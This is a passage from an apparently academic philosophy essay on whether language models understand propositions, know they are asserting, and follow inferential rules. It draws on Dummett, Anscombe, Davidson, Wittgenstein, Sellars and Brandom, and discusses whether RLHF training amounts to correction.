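2. The mushroom is poisonous.
3. So we should leave it.

Anna asserts line 2, but she doesn't assert the same words where they occur in line 1. If asserting were part of what the words meant, they would mean something different in the two lines, and the argument would fail in the same way as "If this is a bank, we can fish from it; this is a bank, since it cashes cheques; so we can fish from it." But the argument about the mushroom is valid, so what Anna understands in line 1 can't include an act of assertion.

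This is a strong objection to any view on which understanding a proposition involves asserting it, but it doesn't show that understanding involves no practical ability. Suppose Anna accepted lines 1 and 2 but had no idea how Ben got line 3. We would doubt that she had understood line 1, even if she knew the dictionary definition of "poisonous" well.

Dummett raises the same problem for truth conditions in general. Knowing a sentence's truth conditions can't consist in being able to state them, because a person could state them in words she didn't understand. For example, someone who doesn't know what "poisonous" means can still say that "This mushroom is poisonous" is true if this mushroom is poisonous.

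Rumfitt says more about what the knowledge consists in. He wants to tell his friend Kurt, who speaks only German, that dogs bark, so he says "Hunde bellen". To succeed, he relies on Kurt to be disposed to make four inferences:

- from the premise that "Hunde bellen" is true to the conclusion that dogs bark;
- from the premise that dogs bark to the conclusion that "Hunde bellen" is true;
- from the premise that dogs don't bark to the conclusion that "Hunde bellen" is false;
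- from the premise that "Hunde bellen" is false to the conclusion that dogs don't bark.

Kurt could know that "Hunde bellen" means that dogs bark and still fail to make these inferences, much as Carroll's Tortoise accepts premises without drawing the conclusion. So Rumfitt holds that knowing truth conditions is having a set of inferential dispositions, and he hopes this will help end the dispute between truth-conditional and inferentialist theories.

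I think this is only a partial answer, because the four inferences connect a sentence with a proposition Kurt can already think.

Inferences like the one from "'Dogs bark' is true" to "Dogs bark" don't explain what it is for someone to think that dogs bark. They are also too easy to make in a person's own language. Someone who has never heard of amatoxins can go from "'It contains amatoxins' is true" to "It contains amatoxins" just by deleting a few words. To grasp the proposition, he would need inferences that connect it with other propositions, such as the inference that the thing isn't safe to eat.

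### Hard cases

A boy who has never been able to speak, write or sign could still seem to understand what his sister asserts. Suppose he takes a mushroom out of the basket when she says it is poisonous, and looks at her in confusion when she later says the same mushroom is good to eat. Dummett might treat him as one of the exceptions and say that he knows what it would be to make the claim and lacks only the means, but then the premise would no longer require an ability to assert.

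The boy must be able to recognise other people's assertions to understand what his sister is doing, since she might be joking, but he doesn't seem to need this ability to understand the proposition. If he could read, he could understand "This mushroom is poisonous" on a torn piece of paper without knowing whether anyone had ever meant it.

Suppose a woman in hospital is awake but completely paralysed, and a visitor mentions that the mushrooms in last night's soup were poisonous. She can't warn anyone, but she can infer that the other guests are in danger, and feel relieved when the visitor says it was a mistake. She can still move from one claim to another, even though she can't make Sellars's departures from language into action.

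Dummett demands that understanding show itself in use. He agrees with Wittgenstein that a dog can't expect its master to come home next week, because nothing the dog could do would show that it expected this. It's reasonable to count what the woman *would* do if she could move, so she can meet this demand. Someone paralysed from birth is a harder case, because we may have no idea what she would do. We would then lack evidence that she understood, but she might still understand.

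Some claims have almost no practical consequences, even for a healthy person. Rumfitt's example is that π is a transcendental number, meaning that it doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x² − 2 = 0. A student who learns this can infer that π isn't a fraction or the square root of one, and she can refer anyone who doubts the claim to the person who told her. So if understanding requires knowing what difference a claim makes, that difference must sometimes lie almost entirely in what else to say and infer.

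Animal alarm calls are at the other extreme, because they seem only to prompt action. Vervet monkeys run up a tree when they hear the call for a leopard and dive under bushes when they hear the call for an eagle. This could be a mere reflex. Rumfitt describes an experiment with Diana monkeys, which also have separate calls for the two predators. Researchers played the monkeys an alarm call and then, five minutes later, the sound of a leopard or an eagle. The monkeys showed considerably more alarm when the call was for the other predator than when the two matched. This suggests that the calls had led them to expect a particular predator. Even here, what the monkeys come to expect is better evidence that a call has some content than the fact that they run.

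The last case is a layman using an expert's word. Ben reads in the field guide that the mushroom contains amatoxins, and tells Anna so. He couldn't identify an amatoxin in a laboratory. If Anna asks what he means, he says that amatoxins are a kind of poison and hands her the book. He can assert the claim and legitimately answer a challenge by referring her to the book, but he understands the claim only partly. Someone who thought amatoxins might be vitamins could say the same sentence and hand over the same book while understanding even less.

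So a person can assert a claim that he barely understands, and the silent boy understands claims that he can't assert. How much each understands seems to depend on what he can infer. The standard for understanding can't be so high that only toxicologists understand the word "amatoxin".

### Knowing facts about one's own words

Being able to explain a word is not a good test of understanding it either, since a speaker may be competent with an expression and have no idea how to begin explaining it, as Waights Hickman (2020) points out in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*. But she denies that competence is only know-how. She defends *semantic cognitivism*, the view that part of speakers' competence is knowing facts about what words mean and how combining them affects meaning. Much of this knowledge is implicit, but speakers can use it in their reasoning.

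Gareth Evans denied this last claim. An ordinary belief can serve many purposes. For example, the belief that a mushroom is poisonous may help one person avoid it and another commit murder. Evans thought that we use the information behind our grasp of language only to speak and interpret speech, and that it therefore doesn't count as real belief or knowledge.

Waights Hickman replies with everyday examples. David wants to arrange with Natalia to buy a surprise present for Jane, who is sitting at the same table and speaks only English. Speaking Spanish throughout would be rude and make Jane suspicious, so he says, "Let us meet at the market tomorrow and look for a *regalo*." The fact that "regalo" means "gift" is one of his reasons for choosing the word, along with his belief that Jane doesn't know it and his wish to keep the secret. On Waights Hickman's view, a fact can guide a person in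 this way only if she knows it, so David must know what "regalo" means.

An obvious objection is that people rarely choose their words so carefully. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, who thinks of competence as know-how, says that we ordinarily just hear the meaning in the words. Waights Hickman compares speakers to a chess player who is thinking about strategy, not about how rooks move. The player still relies on the rules, since she would notice if someone tried to move a rook diagonally. This is plausible, but Hornsby could say that spotting the illegal move is more know-how. Waights Hickman admits that her examples can't prove that speakers have rational access to *every* fact about meaning.

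Even if semantic cognitivism is true, it doesn't make inferential mastery unnecessary. Knowing that "regalo" means "gift" helps David only because he can work out what follows from it. The word's meaning is also a fact about Spanish, and a person can understand the proposition that someone is looking for a gift without knowing any Spanish.

### What is left of the premise

The mushroom argument rules out the version of the premise that requires actual assertion, and the silent boy is strong evidence against the version that requires an ability to assert. Rumfitt gives another reason to doubt the ability version with the sentence "It is raining but no one is asserting that it is raining." We understand this sentence and can suppose that it's true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting it would make it false. A defender of the ability version could reply that we understand the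 whole because we can assert the parts. That may explain our understanding, but it can't explain the boy's, because he can't assert the parts either.

The defensible version of the claim is that understanding a proposition requires some ability to use it in inference. No single inference seems to be required. A herbalist might insist that poisonous mushrooms don't hurt people who have a clear conscience. We would take him to have a strange belief about poison, as long as he got enough else right, though it's hard to say how much is enough.

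A truth-conditional theorist may object that the ability to infer is only a result of understanding. She may be right, but the premise doesn't depend on which explains the other. If understanding a proposition always brings some ability to use it in inference, then a system without that ability doesn't understand the proposition.

This version of the premise isn't about whether a speaker has agent's knowledge of her own act. The silent boy has never made a claim, so he has no assertions of his own to know about, but he can still understand that a mushroom is poisonous. If a chatbot doesn't know what it is doing when it tells Anna that her mushroom is poisonous, that may be a reason to deny that it is *telling* her anything, but it is not by itself a reason to deny that it understands the proposition.

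## Knowing what one is doing in speaking

People normally tell each other things on purpose. So to understand what it is for a speaker to know that she is telling someone something, we can start with how people know what they are doing when they act on purpose. Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), a British pupil and translator of Wittgenstein, wrote the book that most later work on this question starts from.

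### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If Anna asks Ben why he is picking a mushroom and he says it's for the stew, he gives a reason for acting. The question has other senses. If she asks why it is going to rain, he will mention evidence. If she asks why he knocked a cup off the table and he says a noise startled him, he explains what happened without giving a reason for acting.

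A person can also reject the question. If Anna asks Ben why he is standing on her scarf, he may say, "I didn't know I was." In that case he wasn't standing on it intentionally, at least until she told him. Answering "For no particular reason" doesn't reject the question. Someone who doodles during a phone call may give that answer and still be doodling intentionally.

On this account, a person who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Anscombe adds that she knows it *without observation*. People know the position of their limbs in this way, and can usually say whether their knees are bent without looking. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's remarks about limbs, and points out that extending it to intentions requires a different account of how such knowledge can be corrected. Not everything a person knows without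 observation is intentional. When her leg jerks as she is falling asleep, she can tell without looking, but she had no reason for jerking it.

A speaker can know what he is doing without silently commenting on it. Anscombe argues that when we call an action intentional, we aren't mentioning an extra feature that was present at the time, and she rejects the idea that an inner act of intending settles what a person is really doing. Ben may be thinking about lunch while he talks about mushrooms, but he still knows that he is telling Anna something, because if she asked "Why are you telling me this?" he could answer without first having to find out that he was.

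What a person knows about her action also depends on how we describe it. In an essay reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe (1981) gives the example of someone who puts a book down on a table and thereby puts it in a puddle of ink. This single action is intentional *under the description* "putting the book on the table" and unintentional under the description "putting the book in the ink".

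### The list and the basket

Anscombe's best-known example is a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. Suppose cream is on the man's list, the shop has it, and he doesn't change his mind, but he comes home with yoghurt. The mistake is in what he did, so he can correct it by going back to the shop, but not by changing "cream" to "yoghurt" on the list. Now suppose the detective writes "cream" when the man has put yoghurt in his basket. That mistake is in the record, so the detective should correct the record rather than swap the yoghurt for cream.

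The two lists may contain the same words, but one has to match the basket, while the basket has to match the other. Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Anscombe compares a person's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing to the shopper's list. Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, contrasts this view with a traditional one on which all knowledge is speculative, meaning that it passively reflects how things already are. Anscombe describes practical knowledge, in a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands".

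"Cause" could mean two things here. An *efficient* cause brings something about, as a push makes a door close. A *formal* cause makes something the kind of thing it is, as the arrangement of bricks makes them an arch. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the later sections of *Intention*, argues that Anscombe meant both. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she denied that an intention and the act that carries it out are related as cause and effect. That denial fits the formal reading better.

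Both readings make sense of Ben's remark. His knowledge that he is warning Anna affects how he speaks, because it leads him to raise his voice when she doesn't look up. It also helps make his remark a warning, since the same sounds would not be a warning if he were practising his pronunciation.

Anscombe herself raises a difficulty with comparing knowledge to a shopping list. A man with "cream" on his list and yoghurt in his basket doesn't know that he is buying cream, because he isn't. So perhaps there are two things to know: what he intends, which he knows without looking, and what is happening, which he can find out only by looking. Anscombe later considers a man who directs a project without seeing it, which raises the question of what he knows if nobody carries out his orders.

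Eylem Ozaltun thinks that practical knowledge, as Anscombe understands it, is knowledge of what actually happens. Many readers have concluded that it must be in some way independent of what happens, which Ozaltun considers a misreading. The director's case does seem to allow for Ozaltun's reading. If the builders are following his orders, he may know that a wall is going up, because it is going up on his instructions. He only believes it if they have all gone home. His knowledge can fail, but this doesn't show that he only ever knew his own plans.

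### Four descriptions of one remark

Anscombe works out how several descriptions of one action fit together with the example of a man at a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply, and poisoning the people who live there. If we ask why he is doing any one of these things, the next gives the answer. We can put Ben's remark in the same kind of order:

1. He is making sounds.
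2. He is uttering the sentence "This mushroom is poisonous."
3. He is asserting that the mushroom is poisonous.
4. He is warning Anna.

He makes the sounds to utter the sentence, utters the sentence to make the claim, and makes the claim to warn her. He may also be frightening a jay in the tree above him, but if he hasn't noticed it, that description isn't part of the series.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished similar layers in speech. Ball, in *Speech Acts, Actions, and Events*, sets them out and considers whether they are one action or several. Anscombe and the American philosopher Donald Davidson say they are one action. The man who cut off Charles I's head didn't have to do anything further to kill him. Ball explores the opposite view, which Alvin Goldman defended. Someone who votes by raising her arm could have raised it in a meeting with different rules without voting,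 so perhaps voting and raising her arm are two actions. Whether Ben performs one action with four descriptions or four actions at once, we can still ask which of them he has to know about.

The speaker knows very little about the sounds he makes as sounds. Like most people, he couldn't say what his tongue does when he pronounces "poisonous". Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argues that a speaker still knows this movement under one description: moving his mouth in just the way needed to say the words he has in mind. That is true, but his knowledge of the movement then depends on his knowledge of the words.

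Even the words needn't be very clear to Ben. A minute later, he may not remember whether he said "poisonous" or "toxic". Someone who grew up with two languages may tell her brother that dinner is ready and not notice which language she used.

It is much harder to see how Ben could be ignorant of the third description. If he sincerely said, "I didn't know I was claiming anything", we would suppose he had been reading out a label or rehearsing a part, and Anna would stop asking him how he could tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anscombe apparently thought people can only do some acts intentionally, perhaps including paying, hiring and marrying. Other philosophers reply that people can do even these things unintentionally, so it isn't certain that asserting must be intentional.

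Suppose a guest in a radio studio wrongly thinks the microphone is off and practises the line "The bridge is closed." Drivers all over the county turn round. Once he explains, people will ask him to clear up the misunderstanding on air, but nobody will ask him for evidence that the bridge is closed. This suggests that he only seemed to make an assertion, rather than making one by accident, even if his listeners were entitled to rely on what they heard. He is still responsible for the effects of seeming to make one.

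But speakers can't escape an assertion just by denying that they meant one. Anscombe imagines that the man at the pump knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the man as poisoning the household intentionally, even if he had no wish to harm anyone. Similarly, a press officer who announces that a company's mushrooms are safe, knowing they aren't, may later say that she was only reading from a sheet of paper. But she knew the reporters would believe her, and her job was to convince them.

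Ben can warn Anna without knowing that he is doing so. If he mentions the mushroom just to pass the time, not knowing that she is about to eat it, she may still thank him for the warning. Other descriptions of what a person does become true only later. Anscombe points out that a gunman who shoots a man has killed him only if the man dies, even though the gunman has nothing more to do. Likewise, Ben's remark may turn out to have saved Anna's life, but he can't have known that when he made it.

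### Five speakers

The third description is harder to apply to some other speakers.

| Speaker | Knows which words she is uttering? | Knows that she is making a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor on stage | Yes | Knows that she isn't |
| Person reading aloud a language she doesn't know | Only as sounds or letters | Perhaps, but not which claim |
| Sleep-talker | No | No |
| Person who makes a slip of the tongue | Thinks so, but is wrong | Yes, but is wrong about what her words say |
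| Small child | Yes | Yes, though she may have no word for it |

An actor who says "I promise" on stage uses the words with their ordinary meaning but, as Ball points out, doesn't promise anything. She knows this, and she didn't find it out by listening to herself. Suppose her next line is "I feel faint", and just before she has to say it she really does feel faint. She might say the words as part of the play or to get help from the actor beside her. The two could sound identical on a recording. She would know which she was doing, but a doctor in the front row would have to guess.

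If a woman who knows no Finnish reads aloud a card that says in Finnish that the mushrooms are poisonous, she can't know that she is asserting this. But she may know that she is doing more than making noises. If a doctor gave her the card and told her to read it to the Finnish guests because it contains an urgent warning, she knows that she is passing on a warning, though she doesn't know what the warning is.

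The *sleep-talker* rejects Anscombe's question completely. If her husband asks in the morning why she said the mushrooms were poisonous, she will say she didn't know she had said it. If he played her a recording, she would know what she had said, but only as he knows it, or as the detective knows what is in the basket.

Slips of the tongue show most clearly how the list differs from the record. Anscombe describes a slip as a case in which a person acts but doesn't do what she intended. Davidson's example is a man who says "your bat is on hackwards". Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, defines slips as errors of performance in which an agent violates her own governing intention. Suppose Ben means to say that the mushroom is poisonous but says "This mushroom is edible". Anna reaches for the knife. Ben hears what he has said, or sees the knife, and says, "No, sorry, poisonous!"

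Ben needs observation to discover that something has gone wrong, but not to know which word to change. If he had only a record of his own speech, he should have corrected that record when it didn't match the sounds, by saying "I see, I was telling you that it's edible." Instead he corrects the sounds. Researchers have set up a similar mismatch for language models by inserting words into a model's reply. Ben's slip also shows that a speaker can be wrong about what she is saying. Until he noticed, Ben thought he was saying "poisonous", but he didn't know it, because it was false.

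A small child doesn't have the concept of assertion, or at least can't explain it, so it may seem too much to say that she knows she is making one. Anscombe deals with a similar objection about animals. A bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed, and the twig is smeared with bird-lime, a glue for trapping birds. Anscombe argues that we can say the bird meant to land on the twig but not on the glue without supposing that it has any thoughts about descriptions. Similarly, a four-year-old who says "The soup is hot" needn't have any theory of what she is doing. If nobody hears, she says it again. If her brother says that it isn't, she tells him to try it, but if she was serving pretend soup to a teddy bear, she may say crossly that it's only a game. This is good evidence that she can tell making a claim from playing, and that she knows which she is doing.

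### Ten carbon copies

Davidson gives a famous counterexample to the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. He imagines writing on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, and he isn't even confident that it is. But if he is in fact making ten legible copies, he says, he is certainly doing so intentionally, even though he doesn't know that he is doing it.

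One reply is that the copier doesn't make the ten copies intentionally. A woman who buys a lottery ticket hoping to win, and does win, hasn't won intentionally, because success was too uncertain. But she can do nothing to improve her odds, whereas the copier presses hard because that makes the copies more likely to be legible. The reply is stronger the more his success depends on luck.

Another reply is that he *does* know that he is making ten copies. Verbs like "making" can apply to someone who never finishes the action. A woman may be crossing the road even if a car will hit her before she reaches the other side. In the same way, the copier can know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will end up with ten.

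The strength of this reply depends on details that Davidson leaves out. If the copier can lift the sheets, see that the tenth is faint and go over the letters again, then he is still making ten copies, and he may well know that he is. If he has only one chance, it is harder to say what he knows beyond the fact that he is trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related case, in which a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. He still intends to take the shortest route, but it is doubtful that he is doing so.

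A weaker version of Anscombe's claim is safer. Davidson himself thinks that an agent must know what he is doing under *some* description, and the carbon copier in his example knows that he is writing and pressing hard. *Practical Knowledge* also concedes that knowing what one is doing isn't strictly required for doing it intentionally.

Speech has cases like the carbon copier's too. Ben might shout a warning to Anna across a windy valley, unsure whether she can hear him. If she does hear, he warns her intentionally without knowing that he is warning her. He still knows what he is claiming. But a tourist who knows a hundred words of Finnish might try to tell her host that a mushroom is poisonous, unsure whether she has picked the right word. If the word is right, she has intentionally asserted that the mushroom is poisonous without knowing that she has. So a speaker doesn't always have to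 know exactly which claim she is making. The tourist does know that she is trying to tell her host that the mushroom is poisonous. If she didn't know even what she was trying to tell him, it would be hard to see what made her utterance an attempt to tell him anything.

### Mastery without agent's knowledge, and the reverse

An expert who talks in her sleep has inferential mastery without agent's knowledge, but a speaker can also have one without the other while awake. A toxicologist writes "These mushrooms are poisonous" in what she takes to be a private note, but she is typing in a message window and sends the sentence to a hundred colleagues. None of them has better inferential mastery of the claim. She can say which toxin is involved, what would show that she was wrong, and what to do if someone has eaten one. But she doesn't know that she has told anyone anything, and when the replies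 arrive she has to work out what happened from the screen.

The woman with the Finnish card is in the opposite position. She knows that she is passing on a warning, and why, but she can't draw any conclusions from what she says. If a Finnish guest asked her whether he could still eat the potatoes, she wouldn't know.

Inferential mastery and agent's knowledge are less completely separated in her case than in the toxicologist's. She has agent's knowledge under the description "passing on the doctor's warning", but not under the description "asserting that the mushrooms are poisonous". To have it under the second description, she would have to understand the proposition, which seems to require some ability to use it in inference. So a speaker can have a great deal of inferential mastery without agent's knowledge, but she must have some mastery of a claim to know that she is making it.

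A chatbot's good answers about toxins and stews are therefore very little evidence about whether it has agent's knowledge. We need separate evidence for that, and asking the chatbot whether it knows what it is doing isn't enough, because it has learned from many texts by people who know what they are doing.

### Three criteria

Anscombe's account and the cases above suggest three criteria for whether a speaker has agent's knowledge, though she doesn't offer such a test herself. The criteria allow for failure, since the shopper can pick up the wrong pot and Ben can say the wrong word.

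1. **The speaker doesn't read the knowledge off the output.** The sleep-talker who hears a recording in the morning knows what she said, but anyone else in the room knows it in the same way. A language model's own earlier words are part of its input, so the fact that it can correctly report what it has just said doesn't meet this criterion.

2. **The knowledge helps to produce the output.** A man with a vocal tic may feel it coming and know, without listening, which word he is about to shout. He meets the first criterion, but his knowledge is a forecast and does nothing to bring the word about. If Ben's knowledge were different, his words would be different as well, and if the wrong word came out, he would correct the word. This criterion uses the efficient sense of "cause", which Anscombe may not have intended, but it is the sense that an experimenter can test, by changing the state that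 seems to carry the knowledge and seeing whether the words change.

3. **The knowledge concerns the act as an assertion.** A girl practising her handwriting copies out "This mushroom is poisonous." She knows which word comes next before she writes it, and this knowledge guides her pen. But she isn't claiming that any mushroom is poisonous, and she knows that too. So even if a language model keeps track of the word it is about to produce, and this affects what it produces, it may still not know that it is telling anyone anything. A speaker who meets this criterion can distinguish making a claim from reciting, guessing or pretending, and knows which of them she is doing, even if, like the child with the soup, she has no word for it.

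## Following a rule and matching a pattern

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that regularities in the use of words never amount to practical knowledge. For inferential mastery, this means that a model could learn every pattern in how people use "poisonous" and still be unable to reason with the word. The main argument for the premise comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which a teacher trains a pupil to write down series of numbers.

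### What comes after 8

Suppose the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8. The teacher has in mind the rule "add 2 each time", which makes the number in place n equal to 2n. But the pupil's numbers also fit a longer rule:

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

One of the brackets is zero in each of the first four places, so the extra part is zero too. In the fifth place, the extra part is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
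|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Longer rule | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 34 | 132 |

If the pupil now writes 34, he has made a mistake by the short rule but not by the longer one. Multiplying the extra part by a suitable number would make any fifth number correct. Waiting for more numbers doesn't help, because if he writes 10, a similar formula with five brackets fits his numbers so far and departs from the short rule at the sixth number.

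The same problem arises for words. Suppose that by Friday Ben has called forty mushrooms "poisonous", and all forty were. His record fits the rule that "poisonous" applies to poisonous mushrooms. It also fits a rule that "poisonous" applies to poisonous mushrooms through Friday and to harmless ones from Saturday. If he calls a harmless chanterelle "poisonous" on Saturday, we say he is wrong, but nothing in his record makes that so.

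What Ben is disposed to say about mushrooms he hasn't seen yet doesn't determine what his word applies to, because he is sometimes disposed to make mistakes. He tends to call a harmless mushroom poisonous when a dead leaf clings to its stem. If his word applied to whatever he was disposed to apply it to, this wouldn't be a mistake. Sambrotta made a similar point in 2023, arguing that a computer's disposition to draw the right conclusions doesn't settle whether it is following the rules of inference.

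### Two mistakes about rules

Having the words "add 2" in mind and consulting them isn't enough for the pupil to follow the short rule, because he can misinterpret them. Wittgenstein's pupil continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. He has taken "add 2" as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher can give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but he may misinterpret that one too. Brandom gives the name *regulism* to the view that following a rule always means applying an explicit rule. The view fails because nobody could take a first step if every correct step required consulting a rule correctly.

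*Regularism* is the opposite view, that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. It avoids the regress but can't explain mistakes, because it doesn't distinguish what someone does from what they ought to do.

Brandom holds that most rules exist first in practice, in the way people treat each other's performances as correct or incorrect. People put a few of these rules into words only later.

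Sambrotta's 2023 paper uses the regress against the idea that a computer follows rules because of its internal states. This works well against older artificial intelligence, whose programmers tried to write down the rules behind every human skill, but less well against a language model. The model's weights cause the network to compute as it does, much as Ben's neurons cause him to speak as he does. They aren't instructions that something inside the machine reads and might misread.

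Sambrotta himself cites Wittgenstein's remarks about reading. We judge whether a child can read by what she does, and we could identify the relevant processes in her brain only by relying on that test. If so, what goes on inside a network can't show that it isn't following a rule, and the case against the model has to rest on how it learned or on its place among other speakers.

### Correction by someone who knows the rule

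Gauker's complaint about Sellars left a puzzle about how Ben's "brown" could be neither obedience to a rule nor a mere reflex.

Sellars answers that there is a third possibility, which he calls *pattern-governed behaviour*. Such behaviour fits a pattern *because* of the pattern, though the creature doesn't intend to fit it. His example is the dance with which a bee directs other bees to nectar. The bee has no idea of the dance as a whole, but each wiggle has its place in the dance because natural selection favoured bees that danced this way.

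With children, other people do the selecting. A mother who knows how to use "red" smiles when her daughter says it of a tomato, and says "No, that's orange" when she says it of a carrot. The daughter's words come to fit the rule because someone who knows it corrects her, even if she doesn't know it herself. Ben therefore has the habit of saying "brown" because it is the right thing to say, which makes it more than a reflex.

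Sellars also distinguishes rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, so its owner ought to wind it. Similarly, a child ought to say "red" of red things, and at first only her parents can act on this rule. Unlike the clock, she can later act on it herself, correcting her own mistakes and then her little brother's.

The mother's corrections raise the same difficulty, because a finite series of them fits many rules, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 does. Brandom accepts this. Since a correction can itself be mistaken, he thinks that no regularity in how people correct each other determines what is correct, and that we explain some norms only in terms of others. But then a language model's training can't count against it merely because it consisted of a finite number of adjustments. We have to ask who made the adjustments and by what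 standard.

### Whether training a model is correction

In pretraining, nobody corrects the model in Sellars's sense. If the training text includes a joke menu on which the death cap is "very tasty", training makes "tasty" more probable there and "poisonous" less probable, whereas a mother teaching her child about mushrooms would correct "tasty" to "poisonous".

Pretraining is more like overhearing, though the training text contains a great deal of correction, such as forum users telling each other that they have misidentified a mushroom, teachers' comments, and newspaper retractions. People who know the rules wrote most of the text, and they removed many of their own mistakes before publishing it. Children also learn by overhearing, but never only in that way.

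*Supervised fine-tuning*, the part of post-training that uses chosen examples, usually involves the same arithmetic as pretraining, but someone has picked the text because it is a good answer. This is demonstration rather than correction, because the procedure never assesses the model's own answers. It therefore can't give credit for a correct answer in different words. If the demonstration begins with "Don't", the model gets no more credit for the probability it gave to "Never" than for the probability it gave to "Yes".

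*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* comes closer. Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa describe three steps in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* People rank several responses to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score responses so that its scores match their rankings. The developers then adjust the language model towards responses that get high scores. For each pair of responses, the reward model's penalty is

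−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r₁ is the reward model's score for the response that people preferred, and r₂ is its score for the other one. Suppose someone asks whether she can eat a mushroom with a cup at its base, and the two responses are "No, it may be a death cap" and "Yes, if you boil it for long enough". The rater prefers the first. If the reward model scores them 2 and 0.5, the penalty is about 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is about 1.70, and the procedure changes the reward model more.

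The last step trains the model to raise its expected score minus a second penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after fine-tuning. Without this penalty, the model might start producing strange strings of words that the reward model happens to score highly.

This resembles the mother with the carrot. The model produces an answer, someone who can use the word "poisonous" judges it, and the model's later answers change. Arai and Tsugawa therefore count negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense.

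The resemblance has limits. Raters choose the answers they prefer, so if they prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will become more confident. Developers sometimes replace the raters with another language model, but whether that model knows the rules is itself in dispute. For some mathematics problems, developers use a program to check whether the answer is right. The result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but this method works only for questions that a program can check.

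People also continue to be corrected throughout their lives. If Anna tells her chatbot that it has made a mistake, the chatbot may take this into account for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change. Unless the developer has added some kind of memory, it may make the same mistake with her tomorrow. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists the lack of persistent learning during use as one difference between current models and people.

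### Two objections from Sambrotta

Sambrotta (2023) also argues that to follow inferential rules, a speaker must have learned them through praise, blame and other sanctions. In his view, sanctions work only on someone who can appreciate them as rewards or punishments, and present-day machines can't suffer or enjoy anything. He concludes that we can't train these machines this way, although he allows that future systems might be different.

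But few corrections of a child's vocabulary hurt. "No, that's orange" succeeds if the child says "orange" next time. Children may change their words partly because they enjoy approval. That would explain why correction works on children, but it wouldn't show that nothing else could learn from correction. Whether anyone can blame a model for its output is a question about responsibility, and it bears more on whether a model can make assertions than on whether it can reason with a word.

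Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, relies less on suffering. He defends and extends the article named in his title, which argues that language models conform to patterns of inference without grasping their significance as norms. According to Sambrotta, treating an utterance as wrong means taking the speaker to have made a commitment and to be answerable for it, which is more than classifying the utterance. Human learners grow up among people who treat them this way. Fine-tuning gives a model some correction, but he thinks this correction remains statistical.

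Parents can't treat an infant as fully answerable either. If a learner had to be answerable before anyone could correct her, nobody would ever start learning. Sambrotta could reply that parents correct a child as someone who *will* be answerable, while raters don't expect this of a model. Suppose that two girls receive the same corrections, one from her mother and the other from a nurse who privately thinks children will never be answerable. It would be strange to say that only the first girl learned what "red" means, since the nurse's attitude doesn't seem to affect what the second girl can do with the word.

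Sambrotta's main charge is that a model learns, at most, which words typically follow others. The norms it masters in this way are statistical, he says, and "of a wholly different kind" from norms of inference. He thinks a model responds only to these statistical norms and lacks even the incomplete grasp of inferential norms that a toddler may have.

It is hard to see what a statistical norm of this sort would be. Norms, in the sense that Sambrotta's argument needs, exist where people treat performances as right or wrong. Someone wrote "tasty" after "The death cap is very", but nobody treated it as the *right* word to put there. Pretraining alone therefore seems to involve no norms for the model to master, statistical or otherwise. Later stages of training do involve people's judgements, but mostly not about which words go together. A rater who rejects the answer "Yes, if you boil it for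 long enough" rejects it because boiling doesn't make a death cap safe.

The failure of regularism also doesn't establish the third premise. The number series shows that following a rule isn't the same thing as behaving regularly, but the premise requires the much stronger claim that nothing can learn to follow a rule from regularities. One thing can come from another without being the same thing, as a house is built from bricks but isn't a heap of bricks.

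Arai and Tsugawa try to close the gap with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between seeing a rule from inside a community and seeing it from outside. Someone who only watches traffic can predict that cars will stop at a red light, while a driver treats the light as a reason to stop and criticises people who don't. These are two views of the same practice, so a physical process can also be a normative practice. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing computational could involve norms, but it doesn't establish whether a language model is in the driver's position or the watcher's.

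### How much text can teach

Ryan Simonelli starts from the same theory of meaning as Sambrotta but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), he takes having a concept to be mastering the inferential role of an expression. He suggests in the abstract on PhilPeople that training on linguistic data is in principle sufficient for that mastery.

One objection is that text leaves out Sellars's language entries and departures, the links from perception to sentences and from sentences to action. Simonelli can answer this with a distinction from *How to be a hyper-inferentialist* (2025). *Strong* inferentialism counts these links as part of what sentences mean, while *hyper-inferentialism* counts only the rules that relate sentences to other sentences. On hyper-inferentialism, nothing that belongs to the meaning of "red" is in principle missing from text.

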